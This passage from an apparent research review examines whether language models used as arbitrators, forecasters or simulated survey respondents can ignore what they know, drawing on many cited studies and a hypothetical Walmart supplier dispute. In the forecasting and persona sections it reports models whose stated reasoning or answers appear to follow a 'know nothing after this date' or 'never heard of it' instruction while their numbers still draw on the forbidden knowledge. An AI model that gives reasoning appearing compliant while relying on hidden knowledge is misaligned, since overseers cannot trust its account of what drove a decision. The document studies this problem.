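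Sun and colleagues found the problem in grading as well. They compared GPT-4o's grades on 50 answers with those of two people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the people scored 0.90 with each other and 0.79 with GPT-4o. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the key's answer was yes. The student also answered yes, but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. That advice was dangerous enough to make most people hesitate, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because of it, although it had been instructed not to fact-check and to allow errors outside the main answer.

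### Reasoning from a false assumption

An adjudicator must ignore some of what it knows and use the rest to decide the case. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate this with the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model must drop the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. Similarly, a forecaster told to ignore everything after a certain date must set aside what it knows about later events and still use the rest of its knowledge.

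Yamin and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, so guessing would be right about half the time. When the prompt repeated something the models already knew, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with thinking were right at least 90% of the time. When it added a new fact, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they knew, both models did about as well as guessing.

Some of the contradictory questions have debatable answers, however. In one, the model had to accept that heavy rain makes deserts expand and then decide whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The expected reasoning is that more desert means more cacti, but a model could reasonably answer that heavy rain is bad for a cactus. GPT-5's score may therefore understate its ability.

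Yamin and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 160 examples. This raised its accuracy to about 90% when the prompt added a fact, but made little difference when the prompt contradicted one. In other experiments, such training often damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. Lee and colleagues suggest training graders on false answer keys, and would need to check for the same side effect.

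Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested eleven models on formal logic, where the right answer isn't debatable. Some of the six problem sets had false premises, such as that all cats are Siamese. The models were right 72% of the time when the conclusion matched their knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, even though the prompt told them to reason only from the premises. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the difference, but negation did. The difference was about 32 points for arguments by elimination ("A or B, not A, therefore B").

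Arbitrators often reason by elimination. If either Tarnby or Walmart caused the delay, and the emails rule out Tarnby, then Walmart caused it. A model that firmly believes Walmart's purchasing is well organised might accept both premises and still resist the conclusion. The eleven models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old, so the measured size of the effect is probably out of date.

Newer models still have some trouble with false assumptions in open-ended questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and the study found that answers sometimes went back to describing the real world. But the score also covers how well a model explains causes, so it doesn't show how often the models abandoned the assumption. GPT-5.4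 marked the answers, so the marking also depended on a model accepting a false premise.

Joishy and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They first asked the model whether a statement in the problem was true in the real world, then asked it to solve the problem. This reduced the difference from 14 points to 7. Putting both requests in a single prompt gave no improvement.

A tribunal could try something similar by asking the model what it knows about Walmart, then telling it to decide the case without using any of that. This could backfire, because in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models that had stated their own answer became less willing to follow a document. But the prompts differed in an important way. Joishy and colleagues told the model to reason only from the premises, while Jeripity Venkata just announced that a new source disagreed and repeated the question. The model's task would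 also be harder than in the logic problems, where it only had to recognise a false statement. Nothing in the chairs file is false in that way, so the model would have to work out how its impression of Walmart might affect its reading of an ambiguous email. Measuring the name effect with and without the extra question would show whether the question helps.

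## Forecasters told to ignore everything after a date

A model may know both what people think of the parties and how a famous dispute between them ended. Suppose Tarnby and Walmart had gone to court in 2019, newspapers had covered the verdict, and a tribunal now wanted to test a model on the old case file. The tribunal would have to tell the model to decide as if the verdict had never happened.

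Forecasting researchers have tested this kind of instruction more thoroughly than lawyers have, because it would save them years if it worked. Instead of asking a model about the future and waiting to see whether it was right, they could ask about past events and tell it to ignore everything after an earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, call this simulated ignorance and compare it with true ignorance, the state of a model whose training data ended before the event.

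### Simulated and true ignorance

Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

**Brier score** = (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Finland joined that April, so a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If no country had joined, it would have scored (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who remembers every outcome can score 0.

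The 477 yes-or-no questions came from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 201 of them, the answer became known before April 2024, the earliest knowledge cutoff among the nine models, so every model could have seen it in training. The other 276 were supposed to have answers that came after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen them. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, and compared the two groups:

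**Gap** = average Brier score on the later questions − average Brier score on the earlier questions

Without the instruction, the gap was about 0.13. The instruction closed 48% of it, leaving an average gap of about 0.07. The models still did much better on the questions whose answers they were supposed to ignore.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The remaining gaps were 0.010 and 0.111, implying original gaps of about 0.11 and 0.17. So the models started with useful knowledge of the business outcomes, and the instruction removed nearly all of its benefit. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If they are right, the instruction should work better for Tarnby, since most commercial disputes get little coverage, than for anyone re-deciding a famous case.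 But the 201 earlier questions are split among six subjects, so each percentage depends on a few dozen questions at most.

### Reasoning that looks obedient

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering did not help once they had the instruction. The table shows the gap for each type of model with the instruction.

| | Answer directly | Reason in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning-trained models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
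| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the written reasoning for facts from after the date limit. It found none in 98.8% of the answers from reasoning-trained models and 98.2% of the answers from other models. The reasoning-trained models also contradicted themselves less often. People who checked a sample of 36 answers agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time, so it was not just missing obvious violations. The forecasts still benefited from knowledge of what happened after the date limit, even though that knowledge rarely appeared in the written reasoning.

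One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini-2.5-Pro estimated from history that the probability was roughly 10% to 20%, then answered 4%. The lower figure could be an ordinary adjustment, or it could reflect knowledge of what happened in 2023. Other violations were blatant. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash put the chance of a new NATO member at 100% because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they did in March 2023.

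Li and colleagues think reasoning training caused the larger gaps. Developers reward a model both for following instructions and for reaching the right answer, so it may learn to write an argument that appears to follow the instructions but supports an answer it has memorised. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their comparison is weak. It includes only three reasoning-trained models, which may have memorised more than the others. It also counts OpenAI's two open-weight models as non-reasoning models, although OpenAI released both as reasoning models.

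### Whether the later questions were harder

Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, which gives a check on whether the 2025 questions were harder. Li and colleagues compare this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models, which appears to be the gap without the instruction. The fairer figure of 0.07 is still more than six times the human difference.

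The human scores don't rule out a subtler problem, because people read the news while they forecast, whereas a model's knowledge becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, by up to 0.061.

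Even a model that perfectly obeyed the instruction should show some gap on Li and colleagues' test, which treats a gap of zero as success. The model would be forecasting from December 2022, so 2023 should be easier to predict than 2025.

In their best reply, Li and colleagues compare two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024 and so did not include the outcomes, scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a later cutoff, scored 0.136. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general.

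That is fairly good evidence that the instruction failed. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek used memorized outcomes, because the model may instead have used background news from autumn 2024 that GPT-5.1 lacked. Either would break the rule against using anything after 2022, but only using memorized outcomes resembles an adjudicator remembering the verdict. Two models can also be stronger on different subjects, and comparing a single pair can't average out those differences.

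It is also unclear how these questions fit into the study. The two main groups account for all 477 questions and should exclude anything settled in late 2024. Yet one of the questions treated as unknowable was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. The two sides agreed to one in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff listed for the Gemini model whose answer Li and colleagues quote. If other questions were also misplaced, the true gap is probably larger than reported.

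The scores also worsened suddenly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Stale knowledge should make forecasts worse gradually, so a sudden jump suggests that the models had memorised outcomes. But Li and colleagues plotted quarterly averages, which can make a steep slope look like a jump. Zhang and Stadie at first found no significant jumps in four leading models, though their test could have missed jumps smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. When they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made before the events, they found a jump of 0.078.

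### Twin models

The cleanest comparison comes from Zhang and Stadie, who further trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about the same forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's had them removed. Each question had a randomly assigned number of documents, from 0 to 64.

Knowing the outcomes improved the Brier score by about 0.01 after one document and by 0.063 after 64. With no documents about a question, the two copies scored about the same. At 64 documents, the benefit ranged from 0.010 on the questions the uninformed copy found easiest to 0.128 on those it found hardest. Memory therefore helps most when the outcome is surprising. A tribunal that tested a model on famous upsets could badly overestimate how well the model judges a case from the file.

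Even a partial memory of the outcome helps a lot. If a model would forecast 50% without that memory, and the memory moves its forecast halfway to the right answer, its score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, which is three-quarters of the benefit of remembering perfectly. Likewise, an instruction that halved the effect of a perfect memory on the forecast would remove only a quarter of the benefit.

Zhang and Stadie did not tell the twins to ignore the outcomes. Adding that instruction would give a much better measure of the share removed than Li and colleagues' comparison, because the uninformed twin shows how a model answers the same questions without knowing the outcomes.

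### Facts and their consequences

A model told to ignore an event can still use what it knows about the consequences. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with prompts that told the model its memory ended on a certain date, followed by three kinds of question. Some asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who the US president was. Others asked for the meaning of a word like "TikTok", which in 2010 meant the sound of a clock. The hardest asked about the consequences of an event without mentioning it. For example, a model told that its memory ended in 2018 was asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer was 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them to 2021.

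When told to ignore everything after a given date, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 succeeded on average about 82.5% of the time on direct facts, 70.0% on word meanings and 19.2% on consequences. The instruction was evidently better at stopping the models from naming a later president than at stopping them from using what they knew about the pandemic.

The 19.2% probably overstates the difficulty, because a model succeeded only if the instruction changed its answer. A model that answered 2020 from the start would have counted as a failure. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused these questions but kept only those every model answered correctly without a date limit. With the same prompt and measure, GPT-4o's success rate on consequences was 57%, compared with 14% in the original test. The choice of questions may explain much of that difference.

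Reasoning-trained models also did far better on consequences, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A model can work out a definite answer to the Olympics question from the four-year cycle, once it recognizes that it must not use the pandemic. A forecast can't be worked out this way, so memory can move a probability from 15% to 4% without causing a visible error in the reasoning.

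Asking an ordinary model to think step by step can make it worse at ignoring later events. It cut GPT-4o's success on consequences from 51% to 25% on a stricter measure, which required the right answer and not just a different one. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning brings up later events, which the model then uses. They raised GPT-4o's success to 66% by adding two short preliminary steps, in which the model restated its date limit and then recalled relevant facts with their years. A tribunal could easily copy this method, but the model would still fail on about a third of these questions.

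Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 directly whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, while telling it to pretend its knowledge stopped at a date up to nine years before the event. It correctly said no only 72% of the time with the plain instruction, and 90% with both preliminary steps. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) similarly found that telling models to respect a historical date did not stop them from recalling economic data.

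Contract disputes often depend on what someone could have known at the time. Suppose Tarnby's chairs were late because a port closed in March 2020, and the contract excuses delays that a supplier could not have foreseen in December 2019. The arbitrator must set aside the pandemic and its effects on shipping. A model could leave the pandemic out of its reasons and still, because of what it knows, find it obvious that Tarnby should have kept spare hinges in stock.

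### Testing for recall

A tribunal could instead check what the model remembers before relying on an instruction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, did this for company news. They gave Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They then read off the probability it gave to each answer:

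**Recall** = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at 0.9999.

In a separate prompt, Gao and colleagues showed the model 91,357 real headlines from 2012 to 2023 and asked whether each was good, neutral or bad for the share price. Each step up in the model's rating went with a next-day return 0.141 percentage points higher when recall was zero and 0.303 points higher when recall was complete. The ratings were therefore about twice as informative when the model seemed to know the answer already.

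The model was not told to ignore later events, so this test measures how memory enters a forecast, not whether a prompt can keep it out. In *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), Jingyu He, who discussed the work at a conference, also cautions that a model may recall an outcome when asked directly but not use it when reading a headline, and that a headline may trigger a memory that the company's name alone does not. He adds that recall is likely to be highest for large companies and dramatic events, where share prices may respond to news differently. He suggests checking whether hiding the company's name moves the forecast away from the outcome the model recalls.

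Gao and colleagues also found that the link between recall and accuracy disappeared in 2024, after the model's cutoff. This offers only limited support because recall was almost zero for every company that year, leaving hardly any variation to test. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, so the model had some real skill.

In the slides *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), average yearly recall falls well before the December 2023 cutoff, from 0.88 in 2020 to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023. Part of the drop must reflect how eventful 2020 was, but retrospective articles also take time to accumulate. A model may therefore know little about a verdict from the last months before its cutoff.

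The equivalent for a court case is to give the model the parties' names and ask who won, in a session separate from the one that decides the case. *HindsightBench* (2026), a protocol for auditing models that reason about dated decisions, puts the cost of such checks at $19 to $30 for a mid-range commercial model. The protocol's main measure gave a different result when the same model ran with its weights stored less precisely, so a tribunal should test the exact version it uses. If the model names the winner, that is a warning that it may already know the outcome. An answer of "unknown" doesn't rule this out, because the facts in the file could still prompt the model to recall the case.

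### When the adjudicator knows who won

Models don't remember every case, even from the highest courts. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, asked a mid-sized Qwen model to predict 100 recent US Supreme Court decisions and to ignore anything after a date shortly before each ruling. Its Brier score was 0.185, and adding a review step to remove claims based on later knowledge raised it only to 0.187. The same step sharply reduced the model's apparent skill at ranking shares during the first months of the pandemic.

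Zhang and colleagues conclude that precedent and the facts are usually enough to predict a ruling, so the model had little need for later knowledge. The review could also have missed memories that the model never wrote down, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. But the model scored 0.185, which is much closer to the 0.25 it would get by always guessing 50% than to the 0 it would get with perfect memory, so it probably remembered few of the rulings, though a larger model might remember more.

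In early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues found that models had memorised European Court of Human Rights cases, especially much-discussed ones. High accuracy on famous older cases would therefore be poor evidence that a model can decide new ones, so they used recent cases about freedom of expression. On 22 of these, GPT-5.4 predicted the result correctly 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt. Always answering that the state had violated the applicant's rights would have been right 77% of the time.

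Forecasting tests may overstate the danger for an adjudicator, because a forecaster's task is to name the outcome and any memory of it improves the score. The judges who ruled on police searches showed that knowledge can distort a forecast without distorting a ruling. A model applying a clear rule might also keep a remembered outcome out of its ruling, and a Brier score could not show whether it had. But the chairs contract contains no such rule, and a model that remembered that Walmart had lost could easily read the emails about the hinge as supporting that result.

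A model's memory of an outcome matters mainly when a court tests the model on old cases, or when a second supplier sues Walmart over the same change to the hinges after Tarnby's victory has made the news. In both situations, the safest choice is a model whose training data ended before the first verdict, even if a newer one is better at reading contracts. Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a chosen date, but the largest that Gao and colleagues list has about 4 billion weights, far fewer than the models courts are trying out have.

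## Simulated people told they have never heard of a brand

An early knowledge cutoff can keep a verdict out of a model's training data, but not information about Walmart, which has been famous for decades. To test how a model would decide without that information, a researcher needs a company that appears in no model's training data, and the simplest option is to invent one.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test a market research method. Some researchers now have a language model play a thousand survey respondents, because that costs far less than recruiting real people. The model answers as a series of personas, each a short description of a person. One persona may use a product every day while another has never heard of it, but the same model plays both and may have learned a lot about the product.

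### The invented twin

Unlike a forecast or a grade, a persona's rating of a supplement can't be checked against a correct answer. Lee and colleagues therefore paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, and had the same persona rate both. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with the invented "Psyllyer humb". The invented item's rating reflects how generous the persona is, what it thinks of supplements in general and how that sort of name sounds. If the model sets aside what it knows about psyllium husk, the two ratings should be about the same.

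Psychologists have long used invented items to catch people who exaggerate what they know. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire in which people rate how well they know 150 names and things, 30 of which don't exist, and traces the idea to a consumer survey from 1972. Here, the invented items show what a rating looks like without any knowledge of the item.

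The real items were obscure supplements, skincare terms, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. Lee and colleagues looked up each one and recorded whether the known facts about it were favourable or unfavourable, leaving out items with a mixed record. A language model from outside the tested families and a program that generates nonsense words then produced 1,158 candidate twins. The researchers discarded 697 because at least one tested model claimed to recognise the name. They used 178 of the remaining 461, giving 88 pairs with favourable facts and 90 with unfavourable ones.

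Five models from OpenAI and Google played 18 personas who knew little about the subject. In the main condition, the prompt also included a statement that the persona had never heard of the item. The prompt for the twin included the same statement, which would be true of anyone.

### Denying knowledge and rating with it

In a separate test of 24 real items, Lee and colleagues asked the persona directly whether it knew the item. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 96 of these questions and never claimed to know the item. This result is expected, since the prompt had just told them the answer.

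The ratings were different. Items with favourable facts scored 0.324 points higher than their twins on the 7-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.243 to 0.407. The effect was also widespread, as 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins. All five models showed it:

| Model | Favourable items minus twins | Unfavourable items minus twins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.289 | +0.102 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.388 | −0.054 |
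| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.188 | −0.057 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.407 | +0.253 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.348 | +0.141 |

In conditions without the "never heard of it" sentence, the low-knowledge personas rated favourable items 3.89 on average and their twins 3.37, a gap of 0.52. By that comparison, the sentence removed roughly 38% of the gap. But some of the gap was legitimate, because those prompts didn't rule out knowing a particular item, and the personas claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable ones. When they said they didn't know the item, the gap was 0.467, which lowers the estimated reduction to about 31%. An expert persona, free to use its knowledge, rated the favourable items 5.51, so describing a person who knows little probably had a larger effect than adding the sentence.

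Like the forecasters told to ignore later events, the models followed the instruction more closely in their wording than in the numbers they gave. A tribunal would therefore learn little from asking an AI adjudicator whether Walmart's reputation had influenced it.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models struggle to "unknow" things when they play a persona. It proposes a second model that would estimate whether the person being simulated would know a given fact and, if not, make the first model answer again without it. This might catch a fact that the first model mentions, but there would be no stated fact to catch if the knowledge only raised a rating from 3 to 4.

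Models can also deny knowing something and reveal it in the same reply. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested models playing game characters who are present when others speak a language they don't understand. One model replied in character, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," then added that the conversation had something to do with the parking lot. Zhang paired each scene with a copy containing a different secret, so that lucky guesses could be subtracted. Eleven open-weight models used the secret 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most of them correctly stated what the character could understand.

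Five of the six commercial models that Zhang tested rarely leaked the secret in their prompt. But the scoring counted only replies that named the secret, so it could still have had a small effect on ratings without being named. Leaving the secret out of the prompt stopped the leaks altogether.

### Familiarity and content

A favourable item could outscore its twin because the model recognises the name as something real, or because it knows something good about the item. Lee and colleagues used the unfavourable items to tell these apart. Familiarity should raise both kinds of item above their twins, whereas content should raise the favourable ones and lower the unfavourable ones. If each influence is equally strong for both kinds, then:

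**Familiarity** = (favourable gap + unfavourable gap) ÷ 2

**Content** = (favourable gap − unfavourable gap) ÷ 2

For household chemicals, the favourable gap was +0.285 and the unfavourable gap was −0.565. Familiarity is therefore (0.285 − 0.565) ÷ 2 = −0.140, and content is (0.285 + 0.565) ÷ 2 = +0.425, about three times as large in size. A persona told it had never heard of a hazardous chemical still rated it less safe than its twin.

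The negative familiarity figure suggests that the assumption of equal strength is wrong here. A documented hazard probably lowers a safety rating more than a clean record raises it, and the formula counts the difference as negative familiarity.

| Subject | Favourable gap | Unfavourable gap | Familiarity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
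| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

Brands showed the opposite pattern to chemicals. The personas were more willing to buy from a real company than from an invented one, even when the real company had a bad record. Civic organisations with bad records also scored 0.244 points higher than their invented twins, while those with good records scored only 0.052 points higher.

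The average gap across all 90 unfavourable items was +0.077, which is not significantly different from zero. The 32 chemicals and food additives averaged −0.359 and the 32 brands and civic organisations averaged +0.438, so they nearly cancelled out. The other 26 items had a small positive gap. The near-zero overall average is therefore not evidence that the models set the bad facts aside.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question explains the difference. For chemicals, they asked how safe the product was to use around the home, and a documented hazard is directly relevant to that. For companies, they asked how likely the persona was to buy from them, which is more likely if the company exists. This explanation is plausible, but they grouped the subjects this way only after seeing the average, and the two kinds of question were about different items. Asking both kinds of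 question about the same item would be a better test.

An audit of an AI adjudicator could make the same mistake by reporting one average for all companies. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) avoided this in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* by reporting results by group. They put the names of 1,200 companies into sentences whose wording already determined the right label, and found that models favoured Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. But they scored each company against the average of all the companies, so the overall average is always zero and can't show whether models favour every well-known company over an unknown one like Tarnby. Including an invented company would provide that comparison.

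### How good the twins are

"Psyllyer humb" is an imperfect match for psyllium husk. Someone who had never heard of either product might still prefer psyllium husk, because a husk is part of a plant and "humb" has no meaning. *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims* notes that people think food additives with easier names are safer, and that they rely on such cues most when they know little. According to *Consumer Cognition Analysis of Food Additives Based on Internet Public Opinion*, a 2017 study disputed this and attributed the effect to word length. Either way, some of the 0.324 points could come from a preference that a person who knew neither product would share.

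Lee and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the gap was not concentrated among the least plausible twins. But a twin can also resemble its original too closely. When the models rated items without playing a persona, the twins of favourable items scored 0.791 points higher than the twins of unfavourable ones. If a twin takes on some of its original's reputation, the gap between twin and original understates the leak.

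The screening was imperfect too, because it removed only the names that a model reported recognising. Jung and Gonen (2026) found in *PhantomBench* that six models failed to reject invented terms and names 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. A model may therefore reject a name when asked directly whether it exists, yet still treat it as real in another task.

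Ratings of the same pairs by people who had never heard of the items would settle much of this, but Lee and colleagues didn't collect any. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) did compare models with real people, on reading tests. It found that models told to act as schoolchildren scored almost perfectly, while real pupils averaged about 69%, and that more capable models imitated the pupils less well.

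The size of the effect in a real dispute is hard to predict. The items were obscure, so the models had less to set aside than they would with Walmart. But the personas were given only a name, whereas an adjudicator also has a contract and emails.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When the products were otherwise identical, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had a customer rating just 0.075 stars higher, the models chose it about half the time. That first result therefore exaggerates the strength of the preference, because even a very slight preference can decide every choice between otherwise identical products. Walmart's name may likewise matter most in a close case, as pretrial publicity did for jurors.

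### An invented rival for Walmart

The closest design for a test of adjudicators comes from online shopping. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, turned real product pages into templates and filled in either the real brand and product names or invented ones, keeping every other word the same. Four models then ranked each page in a set of five. The average position was 3.21 with the real names and 3.65 with the invented ones.

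Another test combined the names of other real brands with an invented product name. A better-known brand ranked no higher than a less-known one, but even the less-known brand ranked 0.19 positions above an invented brand. Walmart might therefore have an advantage over a new retailer just by being recognisable, regardless of how the model judges Walmart's treatment of suppliers.

For the chairs case, the file would be the template, with Walmart as the buyer in some runs and an invented retailer in others. The invented name shouldn't resemble the original, because "Wolmart" looks like a typo. It would be better to follow Jung and Gonen, who assembled names from parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Several invented retailers would be better than one, in case a name carries an association.

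Every version of the file should state the buyer's size, because otherwise the model could draw on Walmart's enormous size but would have no such information about its replacement. Addresses and product codes would have to change along with the name. Even then, the model may identify the company from the remaining facts. Monaco and colleagues' models could name the original brand in 38% of cases from a page without names.

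To separate familiarity from content, the test needs some real retailers known for treating suppliers well and others known for treating them badly. Suppose Tarnby's share of the $80,000 is 6 percentage points lower against a well-regarded retailer than against an invented buyer, and 2 points higher against a badly regarded one. The familiarity effect is the average of these two changes, (−6 + 2) ÷ 2 = −2, and the content effect is half the difference between them, (−6 − 2) ÷ 2 = −4. Familiarity therefore lowers Tarnby's share by 2 points, while a good reputation lowers it by another 4 and a bad one raises it by 4.

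The researcher should include close files as well as lopsided ones, and could compare two ways of telling the model to ignore outside knowledge. Lee and colleagues told the model that its persona had never heard of the item. A tribunal would more naturally tell the model to ignore what it knows, and one wording may work better than the other.

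## Reviewers shown the name of a famous economist

Someone reviewing an academic paper has far more information than the personas who rated supplements by name, so peer review is closer to the chairs case. Researchers can also easily change the author's name on a paper without changing anything else.

### Four models and 330 papers

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, varied the author names shown to reviewers on 330 recent economics papers. The papers came from 110 journals, three from each, ranging from *Econometrica* to the *Journal of Wine Economics*. The researchers removed the real authors' names and made 27 versions of each paper. Ten versions carried the name of a leading economist from the top of a ranking by RePEc, an online index of economics research. Ten carried an invented name, six gave a university instead of a person,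 and one gave neither a name nor a university.

Four models acted as reviewers for a top journal and each rated every version once, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is), giving 8,910 ratings per model and 35,640 in total. The models were released between July 2024 and March 2025 and were among their developers' smaller ones at the time. The table shows how many points each addition changed the rating by, compared with the anonymous version.

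| Added to the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous man | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Famous woman | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented man | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented woman | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| London School of Economics | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
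| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Nanyang Technological University | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Effects smaller than 0.07 could be chance, and so could Claude's 0.08 for Harvard. Three of the four models clearly favoured famous economists, and all four favoured MIT. For GPT-4o mini, a famous man's name added more than the 0.30-point difference between papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 51st to 75th.

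The effect of a famous name on Llama's scores is probably understated. In a related experiment on anonymous papers, Llama gave an average of 5.7 out of 6, which leaves little room for a name to raise the score. Claude averaged 4.8 in the same experiment, so it had room to give famous names higher scores but did not do so.

GPT-4o mini also rated papers slightly higher when they had an invented name than when they had none. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this difference as indistinguishable from zero, but it is significant by their own figures. Some of GPT-4o mini's response to famous names was therefore a response to seeing any name. Comparing famous names with invented ones removes that part and leaves a fame bonus of about 0.25 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.35 for Gemma, 0.17 for Llama and 0.06 for Claude.

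In the first version of the study, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) found that the bonus did not extend to real but little-known economists. That version used only GPT-4o mini, which made 27,090 evaluations of 30 papers under different names and affiliations, including the names of economists from near the bottom of RePEc's top quarter. On a 10-point score for whether the paper should go out to reviewers, papers under famous names scored 0.38 points higher than those under these lower-ranked names, which did no better than invented names. GPT-4o mini may never have learned anything about the lower-ranked economists, in which case their names gave it no more information than invented ones would.

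These results can't show whether reviewers respond to recognizing the name or to what they know about the person, because everyone at the top of RePEc's ranking is both well known and well regarded. Testing this would need an economist who is famous for something bad, such as faking data.

Neither version plainly told the models to ignore the name, so the results also don't show whether such an instruction would reduce the name's effect, or by how much. The first version added a sentence to one of its prompts, saying that papers by well-known authors or from prestigious institutions are "more likely to receive attention and scrutiny". Papers from Harvard and MIT were still about 2 percentage points more likely to get one of the two best recommendations than papers with no affiliation. The researchers treat the sentence as an implicit warning against favouritism, but a model could just as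 easily interpret it as praise for well-known authors. The later version, which tested four models, had no such sentence.

### A laureate and a novice

Human reviewers can be far more impressed by a name. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* send one manuscript to reviewers under different names. Its real authors were Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the affiliation was the same. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

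| Name on the paper | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

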